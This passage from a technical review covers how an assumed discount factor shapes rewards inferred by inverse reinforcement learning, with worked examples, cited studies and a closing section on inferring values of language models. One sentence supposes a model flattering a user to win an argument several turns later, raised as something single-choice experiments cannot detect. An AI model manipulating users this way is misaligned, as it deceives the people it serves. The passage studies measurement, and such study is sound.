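The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of every action's probability to curve downwards as the reward weights change, with a curvature of at least c everywhere. With unlimited data, the bound follows from this assumption. At the true weights, the assumed model fits worse than a perfect model by exactly the KL divergence, and even the best-fitting weights can't fit better than a perfect model. Moving a distance d from the best-fitting weights worsens the fit by at least cd²/2, so the true weights can't be far from the inferred ones when the KL divergence is small.

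The bound on the squared error is linear in the KL divergence, so halving the divergence lowers the limit on the error itself by only about 30%.

For the learner with a single weight, the true weight is 2.441 at γ = 0.90. An observer who assumes γ = 0.91 infers 2.415, an error of 0.027. The KL divergence between the two policies is about 0.000027. If we know that the weight lies between 0 and 5, c is about 0.0086 and the bound limits the error to 0.08, only three times the actual error.

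Hong, Bhatia and Dragan also bound the KL divergence directly in terms of the discount factors:

KL divergence ≤ 2|A|R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

Here |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward, γ* is the person's discount factor and γ̃ is the assumed one. For the learner, with two actions and rewards of up to 5, the formula gives 22, which is about 800,000 times the true divergence. Putting 22 into the first bound limits the error in the weight to 72, but we already know the weight is between 0 and 5. An analyst who wants a usable number should calculate the difference between the policies rather than use the general formula.

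The formula S = −(L_θθ)⁻¹L_θγ gives a finite slope only if the curvature matrix L_θθ has an inverse at the estimate. Strong log-concavity guarantees this inverse and limits how large the slope can be, because it requires curvature of at least c in every direction, at every value of the weights and for every action. A slope can exist without strong log-concavity, but then the slope describes only the neighbourhood of the estimate.

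The assumption of strong log-concavity also explains why Hong, Bhatia and Dragan's result doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's. Potential shaping creates directions in which the likelihood is flat, and there c would have to be zero. The assumption therefore excludes the rewards that Skalse and Abate's theorem depends on.

### Does the assumption hold?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan give a simple example using a grid of nine squares. Going up from the centre is the best move when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. An analyst who sees the agent go up can't tell which range applies, and a small error in the model could move the estimate from one range to the other.

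They also show how large the error in the inferred reward can be without the assumption. For any environment with continuous actions and any set of observations, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the analyst's model predicts, but whose reward weights differ from the inferred ones by a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. This person overvalues tiny ranges of actions around exactly the ones the analyst happened to observe. The researchers consider this too contrived to worry about in practice.

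Their experiments are encouraging. In three small gridworlds, an agent can walk to a goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, and an analyst tries to infer the goal's value. The analyst assumes γ = 0.98, but the agent uses a lower value and so is more drawn to the waypoint. The error in the inferred value grew less than proportionally with the KL divergence and showed no sign of a sudden jump. They also trained a policy to imitate ten people playing the game Lunar Lander, and the inferred reward improved as the assumed model came closer to that policy.

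Each of these experiments had only one unknown number, which the analyst searched for between 1 and 4 in the gridworlds. The troublesome pairs of rewards can hardly arise under such tight restrictions, so the experiments support using restricted rewards but don't test the situation in Skalse and Abate's theorem.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* raises three objections to this work. It calls strong log-concavity "a rather opaque condition" and points out that Hong, Bhatia and Dragan don't establish whether it usually holds. It also objects that they assume a single best-fitting reward, which most real problems don't have. Finally, it objects to the squared distance between weights, because doubling a reward can produce a large distance without changing the ranking of any policies, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but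 rank policies in opposite ways.

The first two objections are strong. An analyst can check the curvature at an estimate but can rarely check it everywhere, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan warn that someone who relies on the bound when the condition fails could make a catastrophic error without knowing it. The objection about distance is less decisive. The STARC distance has the opposite weakness, since it gave a 1% error in the cost of practising the same score as the worst possible mistake. Which distance is better depends on whether the analyst needs the size of a value or only the ranking of policies.

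### When no discount factor is right

So far we have assumed that the agent has some discount factor and that the analyst got its value wrong. But people may not discount by a constant factor at all. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, point to extensive research in the behavioural sciences suggesting that hyperbolic discounting describes humans better. In this form, a reward t steps away has the weight

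d(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

With k = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The first step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.5, the second by 0.67 and the third by 0.75. Exponential discounting would multiply it by the same γ at each step.

Hyperbolic discounting can make preferences change as time passes. In an example from the 2025 paper, a person can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1. Exercising then gives −16, and its benefits give 30 one step later. Going home at any point gives 0 and ends the episode. With k = 1, buying the membership and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which is better than going home. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. Exponential discounting is the only form that never produces such reversals.

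An analyst therefore has to decide how the person deals with them. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naïve person buys the membership, expecting to exercise, but then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees going home and doesn't buy the membership.

The naïve person buys a membership and then goes home. Under exponential discounting with these rewards, this is worse than going home at once for every γ, because the membership costs 1 and brings nothing. An analyst who assumes perfectly optimal behaviour, exponential discounting and a reward of zero for going home would have to infer that the person doesn't mind buying memberships, or even enjoys it. Trying other values of γ would not correct this error.

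Skalse and Abate study noisy versions of all three types in environments where every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, because the hyperbolic weights add up to infinity over an endless future. For naïve and sophisticated agents, unlimited data determine the reward up to a modified form of potential shaping. This ambiguity becomes harmful when someone uses the reward with another discount function. If the agent's weight on the next step differs from γ, then in almost any environment and for any true reward, some other reward produces the same behaviour in the agent but has different optimal policies from the true reward under exponential discounting with γ.

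So even an analyst who knows that a person discounts hyperbolically, and knows k, can't always work out from behaviour alone what a consistent planner should do on that person's behalf. These results apply when the analyst uses the correct discount function, and Skalse and Abate leave the case of a wrong one to future work.

### What the sensitivity measure can test

We can still use the measure to test some errors in the form of the discount function, using Jørgensen's method of treating a simple model as a richer one with an extra parameter fixed. For example, we can add a present-bias factor b, so that a reward t steps away has weight bγᵗ, while an immediate reward keeps its full weight. Exponential discounting is the special case b = 1.

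For the learner with a single weight, the log-odds of practising become bγθ, so the inferred weight is θ = ln 9/(bγ). At γ = 0.9 and b = 1, its slope with respect to b is −2.44. If b were 0.7, extrapolating from this slope would give a weight of 3.17, and re-estimation would give 3.49. The observer can therefore tell that assuming present bias would considerably raise the inferred value of skill, without knowing whether the learner is present-biased.

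A prediction can pass this test and still be wrong. Suppose the observer wants to predict behaviour when skill arrives later than the next session. A lower b raises the inferred weight but reduces the importance of the delayed reward by the same proportion, so the prediction has a slope of zero with respect to b. The table compares this prediction with the behaviour of a hyperbolic learner whose k is 0.105, which discounts a reward one session away to 0.905 of its immediate value. All the learners practise 90% of the time when skill arrives in the next session.

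| How the learner discounts | Skill arrives 10 sessions later | Skill arrives 50 sessions later |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 70% | 50% |
| Exponential, γ = 0.9, with any present bias b | 70% | 50% |
| Exponential, γ = 0.934 | 77% | 52% |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.105 | 77% | 60% |

An observer who tested only b would conclude that the form of discounting doesn't matter. Raising γ to 0.934 reproduces the hyperbolic learner's behaviour at ten sessions, but not at 50.

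The observer would have found the problem by testing a family that contains the hyperbolic form, such as

d(t) = (1 + κt)^(ln γ/κ)

This function approaches γᵗ as κ approaches 0 and is exactly hyperbolic when κ = −ln γ, which is 0.105 at γ = 0.9. At κ = 0, the log-odds of practising with a ten-session delay rise at a rate of 4.4 per unit of κ. Extending that slope to κ = 0.105 predicts a practice rate of 79%, close to the correct 77%. The slope describes only increases in κ, since 0 is the lower limit of κ in this family.

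The same calculation thus gives a slope of zero for one alternative to exponential discounting and a large slope for another. The analyst first has to think of the right alternative and decide whether the agent is resolute, naïve or sophisticated wherever those differ. Even an exact slope with respect to γ can't reveal an alternative that the analyst left out.

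## Can the discount factor be learned from behaviour instead of assumed?

The discount factor, γ, can sometimes be learned from behaviour, but one agent's steady behaviour in one environment isn't enough. The analyst also needs something like a deadline, a second agent with the same goals, or outside knowledge that two rewards are equal. Without these, the analyst has to multiply the slope of an inferred reward with respect to γ by a plausible range for γ, and published measurements of human patience give a very wide range.

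### How much do people discount?

Lau cites a 2002 review in which Shane Frederick, George Loewenstein and Ted O'Donoghue found that estimates of the discount factor vary a lot with the context and the people studied. The estimates for consumer goods mentioned earlier, from 0.357 for mayonnaise to 0.999 for peanut butter, come from a 2022 study by Kong and colleagues.

If γ is between 0.9 and 0.99, an observer using the zero anchor can infer that the learner who practises 80% of the time when unskilled and 96% when skilled dislikes practising while unskilled. If γ can be anywhere between the mayonnaise value and the peanut butter value, the inferred reward lies between −0.22 and 0.81, so the observer can't tell whether the learner likes practising.

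That range is probably too wide for any single application, since there is little reason to expect people to discount the future at the same rate for music practice and mayonnaise. But a narrow range is hard to defend, because a γ measured in one setting may not apply in another.

A measured γ also has to match the length of the model's time step. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, inferred rewards from the way people crossed roads and overtook cars in simulators. They set γ to 0.99 for everyone. A step in the overtaking task lasts 0.2 seconds, so a reward one minute away counts for only about 5% as much as an immediate one. The participants also took tests of delay discounting, which typically offer a choice between money now and more money later. People discount money far more slowly than 95% a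 minute, so such tests could hardly supply the γ for this model.

Measuring patience also requires an assumption about rewards. Giwa and Lee point to a 1989 experiment by Benzion, Rapoport and Yagil that inferred discount rates from behaviour by treating the reward function as known. Inverse reinforcement learning instead assumes the discount factor, γ, and infers the reward function. An analyst who takes γ from such an experiment therefore relies on its assumption about rewards.

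### What a deadline reveals

Behaviour that follows the same policy over time fits every value of the discount factor γ, because for each value we can infer rewards that would produce that behaviour. This result goes back to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. To learn γ, the analyst needs at least one more equation.

A deadline can make it possible to learn the discount factor from behaviour. Abbring and Daljord describe a study of mobile-phone plans that used the following argument. In the last period there is no future to consider, so people's choices reveal their immediate rewards. Choices in the period before then reveal how much people care about the last one.

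Suppose our learner has a γ of 0.9, finds resting equally pleasant in both states, and knows that skill will be useless after the final session. The practice rates then change as that session approaches.

| State | Long before the end | Next-to-last session | Final session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled | 80% | 74% | 48% |
| Skilled | 96% | 94% | 85% |

In the final session, an unskilled learner's log-odds of practising are −0.06, which is the immediate reward. One session earlier they are 1.05. The difference, 1.11, is γ times the value of starting the final session skilled rather than unskilled. That value is 1.23, the difference in −log π(rest) between the two states in the final session. Dividing 1.11 by 1.23 gives a γ of 0.9.

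The calculation needs a lot of data. With 400 observations of each of the three practice rates it uses, the standard error of γ would be about 0.13, so a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.64 to beyond 1. Narrowing the interval to 0.9 to 0.99 would take over 14,000 observations of each rate. The final session also shows the immediate reward directly, so an observer with these records would hardly need γ to infer that reward.

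### Choices that differ only in their future

When the task has no deadline, the analyst can look for two situations with the same immediate reward but different futures. Abbring and Daljord call this assumption of equal rewards an exclusion restriction.

One of their examples is US insurance for prescription drugs. In the data they discuss, patients pay 25% of the cost of their medicines until the year's spending reaches $2,510, then the full cost until it reaches $5,726. A medicine presumably does a patient as much good at $1,000 of spending as at $2,400, and the patient pays the same for it. But a patient who has spent $2,400 has a reason to buy less, because more spending could soon leave them paying the full cost. That reason depends entirely on the future, so a patient with a γ of zero would ignore the limit until reaching it.

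Another of their examples, a study of petrol-station reward cards, is easy to turn into arithmetic. Suppose a customer earns a stamp with each purchase, and the third purchase brings a gift and empties the card. The customer keeps the stamps in weeks without a purchase. An analyst sees the customer buy in 20% of weeks with an empty card, 25% with one stamp and 32% with two. (These numbers are invented.)

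Not buying is the anchor, with a reward of zero. Let m(n) be −log of the probability of not buying with n stamps. For an empty card or a card with one stamp, the formula for the inferred reward gives

r(n) = log-odds of buying with n stamps − [γ/(1 − γ)] × [m(n + 1) − m(n)]

If the fuel is worth the same to the customer with either card, then r(0) = r(1). Solving this gives γ/(1 − γ) = 0.288/0.0334, or 8.6, so γ is about 0.90. Small errors in the data affect this estimate too. If the customer bought in 31% of weeks with two stamps, the estimate would be 0.94, and at 33% it would be 0.86. We should expect an error of about one percentage point from a record of 2,200 weeks with two stamps.

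### How many discount factors can remain?

The petrol equation has a single solution because γ/(1 − γ) always increases with γ. Other restrictions can allow several solutions. In Abbring and Daljord's three-state example, the first action has the same inferred reward in states 1 and 2 if γ = 0.34 and also if γ = 0.95. An analyst who knew that these rewards were equal couldn't tell from this alone whether the agent was impatient or patient. An agent who heavily discounts a large difference in future rewards can behave the same way as one who lightly discounts a small difference.

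Abbring and Daljord prove that, under mild conditions, only finitely many values of γ can remain once we exclude those arbitrarily close to 1. For some problems, they also limit how many. Suppose that after an agent takes either of two actions and then the anchor action ρ times in a row, the first choice no longer affects which state comes next. The power series for the inferred reward then stops after ρ terms, so at most ρ values of γ satisfy the restriction. For bus engines, ρ is 1 because replacing an engine makes its history irrelevant, so a valid restriction would identify γ exactly.

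The estimate of γ depends on which restriction the analyst believes. Magnac and Thesmar proposed a different restriction, which equates combinations of immediate reward and later value. For the data in the three-state example, it gives a single γ of 0.31. Abbring and Daljord object that analysts can rarely use economic reasoning to judge whether such combinations are equal. An analyst can much more easily judge whether a litre of petrol is worth the same with one stamp as with none.

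Unlike an assumed γ, an exclusion restriction can conflict with the data. Suppose an observer claims that our learner enjoys practising equally in both states. The two inferred rewards differ by ln 6 at every γ, so no discount factor makes them equal. The observer would have to give up either the claim or the zero anchor.

A model with present bias has two unknown discount parameters instead of one, so learning them from behaviour requires more restrictions. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that identifying both requires at least two exclusion restrictions.

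### Two agents with the same goals

A second agent can provide the missing equations instead. Cao and colleagues prove that the policies of two agents with the same reward function identify that reward up to a constant if the agents have different, known discount factors or act in sufficiently different environments. In both cases the transition probabilities have to vary enough between actions, which they do for our learner.

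Observing a second learner with the same rewards but a different discount factor would settle whether the anchor is right. Suppose we know that the first learner's discount factor is 0.9 and the second's is 0.5. If the anchor is right, and both learners find resting equally pleasant in either state, the second will practise 66% of the time when unskilled and 92% when skilled. If the log-policy reward is right, the second will practise 80% and 96% of the time, as the first does.

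Calculating δ, the extra pleasure of resting when skilled, involves dividing by the difference between the two discount factors, so errors in the data affect δ more when the factors are close. An error of one percentage point in the second learner's practice rate while unskilled changes δ by about 0.15. If that learner's γ were 0.86 instead of 0.5, the same error would change δ by about 2.5. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that the estimates are stable only if the equations are well conditioned.

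The discount factors also have to be right. The table shows what the observer would infer from the same two learners under different assumptions.

| Assumed γ, first learner | Assumed γ, second learner | Inferred δ | Reward of practising over resting, unskilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.50 (true) | 0 | −0.06 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.49 | −0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | −0.18 | 0.03 |

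Every row fits both learners perfectly. With one learner and the zero anchor, changing γ by 0.1 moved this reward by 0.16. With two learners, the same change in the second learner's γ moves it by 0.26 in one direction and 0.44 in the other. The observer no longer has to assume an anchor, but the result is more sensitive to the discount factors.

Different environments may be easier to find than agents with known discount factors. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that sufficiently different environments can allow reliable predictions in a new environment even if they don't fully identify the reward.

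### Several agents with unknown discount factors

Yao and colleagues try to infer a shared reward and a separate γ for each expert. They first show that an obvious extension of Ng and Russell's linear programme fails. The extension seeks the reward and discount factors that make the experts' actions better than the alternatives by the largest total margin. For three experts in a four-state environment, it returned discount factors of 0, 1 and 1. It therefore gave two experts who behaved differently the same γ, so no shared reward could make each strictly prefer their own behaviour.

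Their revised linear programme considers only comparisons in which an expert's action can be strictly better, and maximises the smallest margin. A second method extends maximum causal entropy IRL and matches each expert's discounted feature totals. In both methods, an outer search tries different sets of discount factors, and an inner calculation finds the best reward for each set. The outer search uses Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next. In the four-state environment it took at most 100 trials, compared with about a million for a full grid.

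The table gives the entropy method's results for three simulated experts in each environment. Yao and colleagues measured the generalisation error by planning with the learned reward in 100 randomly altered versions of the environment. The error is the average share of the best possible value that the planner lost.

| Environment | True γ | Learned γ | Generalisation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four states | 0.30, 0.50, 0.95 | 0.53, 0.82, 0.98 | 0.21 |
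| Small reward nearby, large one far away | 0.10, 0.45, 0.90 | 0.30, 0.62, 0.98 | 0.04 |
| Walk along a cliff | 0, 0.20, 0.52 | 0, 0.31, 0.55 | 0.00 |

(The paper gives the lowest true value for the middle environment as 0.1 in one place and 0 in another.)

The method ranks the experts correctly by patience, as Yao and colleagues emphasise. But it gets the discount factors themselves wrong, and every error is an overestimate. This is probably because the objective favours solutions with more discounted entropy, which grows with γ. When several sets of discount factors fit within the method's tolerance, it will therefore tend to select the highest.

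Yao and colleagues also tested which discount factors could fit the experts' policies. With two experts in the four-state environment, they found a reward that reproduced both policies for every pair of discount factors they tried, as in the example of the two learners. About 40% of these rewards had a generalisation error above 0.5. With three experts, they searched a grid of discount factors in steps of 0.01 and found an exact fit only at the true values in all three environments. They conclude that discount factors become more identifiable as the number of experts grows.

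For the four-state environment, that result seems to be an artifact of the grid search. The true rewards there are 0 for the starting state and 6, 7 and 10 for the others. If we set the noise scale to 1 and let the final state keep giving its reward, rewards of 0, 8.1, 10.2 and 12 also fit the three policies exactly, with discount factors of about 0.282, 0.471 and 0.896. The exact solutions form a continuous surface in the space of the three discount factors. A grid search that accepts only exact fits will miss nearly all of that surface, but it will find the true values because they lie on the grid. The other two environments have more states and therefore more equations, so the conclusion may well hold there.

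All of this depends on the experts having the same goals. Two intensive-care physicians who take patients off ventilators at different speeds may weigh the risks differently. A method that assumes a shared reward would attribute this to a difference in patience.

### Estimating γ from one agent

Giwa and Lee describe their work as the first attempt to estimate the reward and the discount factor γ together in IRL. They assumed that the probability of a whole trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its discounted reward, then adjusted γ and the reward weights together to make the observed trajectories more probable.

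Their motivating example has five states, and an agent with a γ of 0.35 heads for a state worth 1 instead of one worth 10. When they ran maximum-entropy IRL with an assumed γ of 0.9, a planner using the learned reward made a different first move from the agent's.

In simulated grids, their own method recovered γ to within about 0.02 when only a few states had rewards and 0.03 when many did. In one test with a true γ of 0.8, it estimated 0.79 from 150 trajectories and 0.80 from 240. On a larger grid of 121 states, it estimated a true γ of 0.45 correctly and a true γ of 0.88 as 0.89.

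These numbers look too good for a problem that one policy can't solve. Part of the explanation might be that the rewards depended only on the state, but that restriction isn't enough. Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward fits a steady policy when some V satisfies

log(πₐ/π₀) = γ(Pₐ − P₀)V

for every action a. Halving γ and doubling V leaves the right side unchanged, so another state-only reward fits at the new γ. The accuracy must come from something else, perhaps the fixed length of the episodes or the choice of features. Giwa and Lee acknowledge that different combinations of parameters can give the same likelihood, especially when many states have rewards, and they report only a few of their trials.

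### Why the best γ for imitation can be too low

Xu and colleagues also learn γ from demonstrations, but they look for the value that gives the best imitation of the expert. They tested the linear programme and maximum-entropy IRL on four kinds of simulated grid. Two kinds, with 100 or 225 states, had rewards only at a few goals. In the other two, rewards depended on nearby objects. The expert's γ was always 0.99.

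For each amount of data, they drew 20 discount factors between 0 and 0.99, learned a reward with each from 80% of the demonstrations, and tested it on the remaining 20%. They counted the states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the expert. They repeated this in ten random environments of each kind.

The best γ was below the true value of 0.99 for both algorithms, in all four tasks and at every amount of data. With few demonstrations, the errors usually fell as γ rose from zero, then climbed steeply. The values chosen by cross-validation did almost as well as the best available and consistently better than the true value.

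With a long horizon, a reward in one state can influence choices in distant states. This helps when the reward is right, because the learner can generalise from a few observations to states it has never seen. But with little data, a reward in the wrong place can lead to bad decisions across the whole grid. A shorter horizon limits those errors to nearby states, but the learner then plans less far ahead than the expert did.

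Xu and colleagues express this trade-off as a bound on the value lost by following the learned policy. One part of the bound grows with γ and shrinks with more data, and the other is the loss from planning with too low a γ, which disappears when γ is correct. The bound explains the shape of the curves but is too loose to choose a γ. For 100 demonstrated actions on a 100-state grid, at 95% confidence, the bound never falls more than 1% below the largest possible loss.

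Their proof also relies on the number of possible optimal policies growing with γ, starting from a single policy at γ = 0. This is true only if, in each state, the same action has the highest immediate reward under every candidate reward. If the reward can take any value for each state and action, every policy is optimal for some reward at any γ, so shortening the horizon doesn't rule out any policies.

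The experiments give a reason not to interpret the selected γ as the expert's patience. As Xu and colleagues added demonstrations, the best γ started high, fell sharply and then gradually rose again, even though the expert's γ was 0.99 throughout.

### Does the horizon change the inferred reward much?

Kim and colleagues provide recent evidence from people. They let the number of steps over which the planner adds up rewards vary with the situation, instead of estimating γ. For overtaking, the options ranged from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. A separate learned estimate covers rewards beyond the chosen horizon.

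On episodes held back from training, their model predicted 64.7% of the actions of 52 people crossing a road, compared with 54.9% for a standard method without the variable horizon. For 47 people overtaking cars, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%. The new method took at least four times as much computing time. Imitation without a reward function predicted better than either method, at 68.9% for crossing and 79.4% for overtaking.

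They also compared the rewards inferred by the two methods. For overtaking, the correlation was 0.86, within the range of 0.83 to 0.88 between repeated runs of the same method, so changing the horizon affected the inferred reward about as little as retraining did. For crossing, the correlation was 0.75, somewhat below the 0.80 to 0.85 between repeated runs.

This is mildly reassuring for analysts who assume a horizon, but a correlation can be high even when all the rewards have shifted up or down, possibly enough to change sign. The comparison also provides little evidence about γ itself, because both methods kept it at 0.99.

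The inferred planning depth is also an uncertain measure of foresight. People with more anxiety showed less variation in depth while crossing (a correlation of −0.30), but when Kim and colleagues controlled for task scores, the correlation weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant. In the overtaking task, the researchers' measure of how depth changes near another car was only weakly reproducible between training runs.

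### Assume, bound or estimate?

Assuming a value takes the least work, even with a slope added, but nothing in the fit will warn of a mistake.

Bounding requires at least two estimations and a defensible range for γ, and the result may be too vague to use. It still seems the most honest choice for a single agent with steady behaviour, because more data of the same kind would not narrow the range.

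Estimating γ makes sense when the setting has a deadline or a convincing exclusion restriction, and there is enough data to use it. Estimation replaces an assumption about patience with one about rewards, which the analyst can test like any other fixed parameter. In the petrol example, if the fuel is actually worth 0.05 more to a customer with an empty card than to one with a single stamp, the estimate of γ rises from 0.90 to 0.91. A single percentage point of sampling error changes the estimate by more than this, so an analyst with those records would do better to collect more weeks of data than to worry about small differences in the value of the fuel.

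## What changes when the observed agent is an AI system?

An analyst studying an AI system may be able to look up the discount factor its developers used in training, which nobody can do for a person. But this training discount doesn't determine the system's effective horizon, meaning how far ahead the trained system trades off outcomes. The γ that the analyst assumes when inferring a reward may not match either one.

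The learner who practises 90% of the time in both states shows why. Suppose two developers train programs to behave like this learner. One uses γ = 0.9 and a reward of 2.44 for each skilled session, and the other uses γ = 0.5 and a reward of 4.39. If the training works, both programs practise 90% of the time. A program that has only learned what to do in each state doesn't store γ anywhere, so its training discount can't tell us what it will do when skill takes ten sessions to arrive. (A program that plans afresh with an explicit γ is an exception.)

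With language models, the unit of time may also differ. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and γ in training usually applies per token, whereas a user who asks whether to take $50 today or $80 next month is asking about months. The model's answer may depend more on what people have written about money than on any setting in the training code.

### Reconstructing a training reward

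Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested whether IRL could recover a reward they had used in training. They used reinforcement learning to make the output of two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, less toxic. They then treated text from the retrained models as expert behaviour and toxic text from the original models as the inferior alternative, and used a maximum-margin method to search for a reward that scored the expert text higher.

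The inferred rewards classified sentences as toxic or harmless with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. When the original retraining had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model fell to 50%. Joselowitz and colleagues also trained the models again with the inferred rewards, which lowered the smaller model's measured probability of toxic output from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward. For the larger model, both rewards lowered it only from about 24% to 22%.

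These results show that the inferred reward can replace the original reward, but they are weaker evidence about what the models value. The inferred rewards matched the toxicity labels slightly better than the original reward did, so accuracy on those labels can't measure how close the inferred rewards are to the original. Sixty rounds of fitting also produced 60 different reward functions. Eight of them classified text about equally well, but some mainly punished toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. But an analyst who wants to know which version describes the model faces the identification problem again.

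Their algorithm takes γ as an input and multiplies the features at token t by γᵗ. At γ = 0.99, an insult at the hundredth token would count for 37% as much as one at the start. But γ does not appear in the loss function they describe, which compares scores for whole texts and doesn't model each token as a step in a plan. The slope of that loss with respect to γ would therefore be zero.

### Why a finite text allows γ = 1

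Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model to predict each next token in a set of example answers. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that at γ = 1 this is equivalent to a form of IRL in which the model's scores for possible next tokens act as Q values. The implied reward satisfies

log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

where s is the text so far, a is the next token and s′ is the text with that token added. The left side is the log-policy reward from the machine example, and the two V terms are potential shaping.

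The firm's machine runs forever, so its total reward could be infinite at γ = 1. A text ends, and its value after the last token is zero. Adding the equation over a whole reply cancels every V except the first:

log P(reply | prompt) = total reward − V(prompt)

At γ = 1, the difference in total reward between two replies to the same prompt is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, however the analyst divides the reward among tokens. At a lower γ, the analyst has to multiply each token's log-probability by γᵗ before adding, which can change the ranking of the replies.

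Suppose a model can write two-token reply A, whose tokens it picks with probabilities of 60% and 20%, or reply B, whose tokens it picks with probabilities of 40% and 50%. It then writes A 12% of the time and B 20% of the time. If each token's reward is the natural log of its probability, B's total reward is 0.51 higher than A's at γ = 1, but A's discounted reward is 0.13 higher than B's at γ = 0.3. The ranking switches at γ = 0.44, although every γ fits the token probabilities equally well. Setting γ to 1 is therefore convenient for a finite text, but it isn't evidence that the model doesn't discount.

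Li and colleagues use the implied reward to train models further. Log-probabilities are never positive, so summing them favours short texts. Li and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the log-probabilities given by a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning. In one example, the resulting reward gives a low score to a wrong number in a calculation of overtime pay. Training on this reward improved the scores of four models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on instruction-following tests. But the subtraction leaves only what changed in the second half of fine-tuning, so the reward poorly describes the model's values as a whole.

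### Tokens, turns and tasks

Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, explain what γ means when each step is a token. A correct answer of 300,000 tokens is as good as one of 300 if γ = 1, but the shorter answer is better if γ is below 1.

An analyst could also discount once per task or once per turn, where a turn is each time the model replies or acts. Suppose an agent finishes a task in 20 turns of 500 tokens each and receives a reward at the end. The table shows how much that reward counts at the start with a discount factor of 0.99.

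| When the factor of 0.99 applies | Weight on the final reward |
|---|---|
| After every token | About 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| After every turn | 0.82 |
| After every task | 0.99 |

A factor of 0.99998 per token would match 0.99 per turn here only because every turn has 500 tokens. When turns vary in length, discounting per token reduces the value of later rewards more after a long turn than after a short one, while discounting per turn reduces it equally after both.

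Discounting per token instead of per turn can reverse an inferred value. Suppose a model chooses between two correct answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 400, and picks the short one 75% of the time. The analyst knows that a correct answer is worth 5 on completion. With discounting per turn, both answers arrive at the same time, so the log-odds of 1.10 for the short answer must come from a preference for short answers. With a discount factor of 0.999 per token, the short answer is worth 4.52 at the start and the long one 3.35. This gap of 1.17 is larger than the log-odds, so the analyst infers a slight preference for long answers.

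If developers score each task separately, training gives no weight to later tasks, even with γ = 1 within each task. A coding agent trained this way gets no reward for making the next task easier, unless the current task's score happens to reflect this. The agent may still make the next task easier, perhaps because it learned the habit from human code.

### Values inferred from single choices

Some studies avoid the discount factor by looking at one choice at a time. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, asked models which of eight phrases, such as "not amazing", a speaker would use about, for example, a friend's disappointing cake. They used the answers to infer how much weight each model put on being informative, on being kind and on how the speaker comes across. Instructions to be informative or kind shifted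 these weights in the expected directions, and by more than the same instructions shift people's weights.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments by writing a single token. All twelve were risk-averse. But moving an option within the list could change how much a model valued it, and adding a clearly worse third option could change the strength of the model's preference between the other two.

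An analyst who treats a single choice as complete effectively assumes γ = 0, so the inferred weights may include the benefit of later consequences. A question about a cake is probably self-contained enough that this doesn't matter. But the answer can't show whether a model would flatter a user now to win an argument several turns later, because the experiment ends after that answer.

Weights inferred from single choices can also fail to carry over to multi-round games for reasons unrelated to planning. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave three models 15 choice tests and had them play three resource-sharing games. The models' choices in the tests gave about equal weight to their own payoff and their partner's, but their choices in the games gave almost all the weight to their own. Predictions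 based on the tests underestimated the models' own earnings even in the final round, when no later rounds remained to plan for.

### Fitting rewards to several rounds of play

The games lasted from one to five rounds, so Abels and colleagues could fit a discount factor together with the reward weights. They also fitted the probability that a model looks only one step ahead. Because they used Bayesian methods, their weight estimates average over plausible discount factors instead of depending on one assumed value.

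The final round helps in the same way as the learner's deadline. But giving no weight to future rewards and failing to look ahead lead to the same choices, so the data may not separate them well. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that fitting everything together doesn't guarantee a unique split between preferences and decision-making. Their prior also favours high discount factors, with a mean of 0.8, which matters when the choices reveal little about patience.

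The fitted models predicted new choices better than models that assumed perfect planning, and a fit from one game often predicted play in another. The inferred values were less stable across games. When Abels and colleagues told the AI systems to care only about the environment, the average inferred weight on the environment was 0.99 in a game about avoiding a shared loss and 0.42 in a game about a shared resource. The difference could come from the AI systems or from a mistake in how the analysis describes one of the games.

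*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) applies IRL to records of experts completing tasks, including tasks on Android phones. A language model writes candidate reward functions as code, and an evolutionary search improves them. People can read and check this code more easily than a neural network. But the code can still be ambiguous, because a line that rewards progress towards a goal may describe something the expert valued, or it may be potential shaping that leaves behaviour unchanged only at one γ.

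### How patient are language models?

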